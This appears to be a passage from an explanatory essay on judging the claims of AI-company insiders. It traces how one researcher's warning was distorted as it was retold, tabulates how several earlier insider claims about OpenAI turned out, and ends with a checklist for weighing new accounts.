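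Retelling introduces further errors, as it did with Coxon's thread. He had reported what the people building AI believe, but The Citizen's *AI insider warns humanity could be extinct by end of decade* presented this as his own belief. He does call himself a doomer, but the change made testimony about many people look like one man's forecast. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, worries that people who repeat the warning drop the word "could" and so present a possibility as a fixed date. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called Coxon a former safety researcher for both companies, though he had spent nearly all of his three years on pretraining.

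Amodei's retelling made Coxon sound friendlier to Anthropic than he did in his own thread. According to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, Amodei told CNN that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company when he left, and had been criticising the whole industry. Coxon may have said something like this elsewhere, but he wrote in the thread that neither company is acting responsibly.

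Repetition can also make a claim seem better supported than it is. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, without any new evidence. In a related process called an information cascade, people set aside their own doubts because many others accept a claim, and by joining them make it more convincing to the next person. Either process can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence for or against him. If ten people at a conference say that OpenAI will support a bill, and all of them heard it from one person who had dinner with a lobbyist, a listener has only one source, and that person's knowledge is second hand.

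But a listener who ignored everything she could not verify would have to rely on press releases, whose writers often have stronger reasons to mislead her. She might also read her own hopes into a company's public statements, as the campaigner did with her contacts. People who regularly share private information lose trust if they are often wrong, so someone with a long and accurate record deserves more trust than a stranger. Second-hand claims are also sometimes right. Anyone who dismissed Coxon's report of his colleagues' fears as gossip would have had to reconsider when Hubinger replied that evening.

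### How earlier accounts turned out

Nobody seems to have systematically checked the accuracy of insiders' claims about AI companies. Outsiders can partly judge the five claims below. *The Washington Post* reported the claim about rushed tests, and in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing about the engineer's forecast.

| Claim | What it reported | What came later |
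|---|---|---|
| **November 2023:** OpenAI has a new system, Q*, that some of its researchers think could threaten humanity. | An event, and a forecast | OpenAI released a reasoning model in September 2024. No such catastrophe has followed. |
| **2023:** OpenAI is months away from runaway self-improvement. | A forecast | It did not happen within months. |
| **May 2024:** OpenAI's exit papers threaten the vested shares of people who refuse to sign. | An event | Company documents confirmed it. |
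| **July 2024:** OpenAI rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date. | An event, and an inference about motive | A member of the preparedness team conceded that the tests had been squeezed into a week. The company denied cutting corners. |
| **September 2026:** Pressure to race will make companies cut corners. | A forecast | The evidence is mixed. OpenAI shelved one model with known faults, after releasing another that testers could not show to be safe. |

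The insiders were most accurate about events. Coxon's account gives the first claim some support, because he says OpenAI gave him early access to Q* in late 2023 and he watched it reason through a crossword. The insiders were less accurate in predicting what the technology would do, which their jobs may have helped them guess but could not show them. Five cases are too few to prove a pattern, and claims about events are also the easiest to confirm with documents. The engineer's forecast is second-hand, and Newport does not name the engineer.

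One failed forecast should not ruin a forecaster's reputation if he gave it a modest probability. Mowshowitz makes this point in *AI #194* about predictions for 2027, including one by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose baseline scenario now has AI rapidly improving itself that year. Suppose an observer trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives such an event a 30% chance while the other gives it 1%. Her confidence that the first is the better forecaster should fall from 50% to 41% if the event doesn't happen, and rise to 97% if it does.

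A warning can also prevent what it predicts. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees told a court that the company would betray its mission if its nonprofit parent gave up control, as the company then planned. The next month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The former employees may have helped change the plan, so the reversal does not show that they misjudged it. If Coxon's thread makes companies more careful, his forecast that they will cut corners may turn out wrong for the same reason.

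### Weighing a new account

An outsider who reads a new insider's account can take these steps in order.

1. Find the insider's own words, and ignore the headlines and summaries.
2. Separate the events she witnessed from her colleagues' stated views, her guesses about motives and her forecasts.
3. Ask whether her job, and the time she spent in it, would have let her know each of these things.
4. Check one or two claims that a document, a date or a named colleague could confirm, and trust the rest a little more or less depending on the result.
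5. Trace every supporting account to its source, and count people who rely on the same source once.
6. Consider what she gains or loses by speaking, and do the same for whoever answers on the company's behalf.
7. Estimate how much likelier the account would be if the company had the intention than if it did not, and write down what future event would change that estimate.
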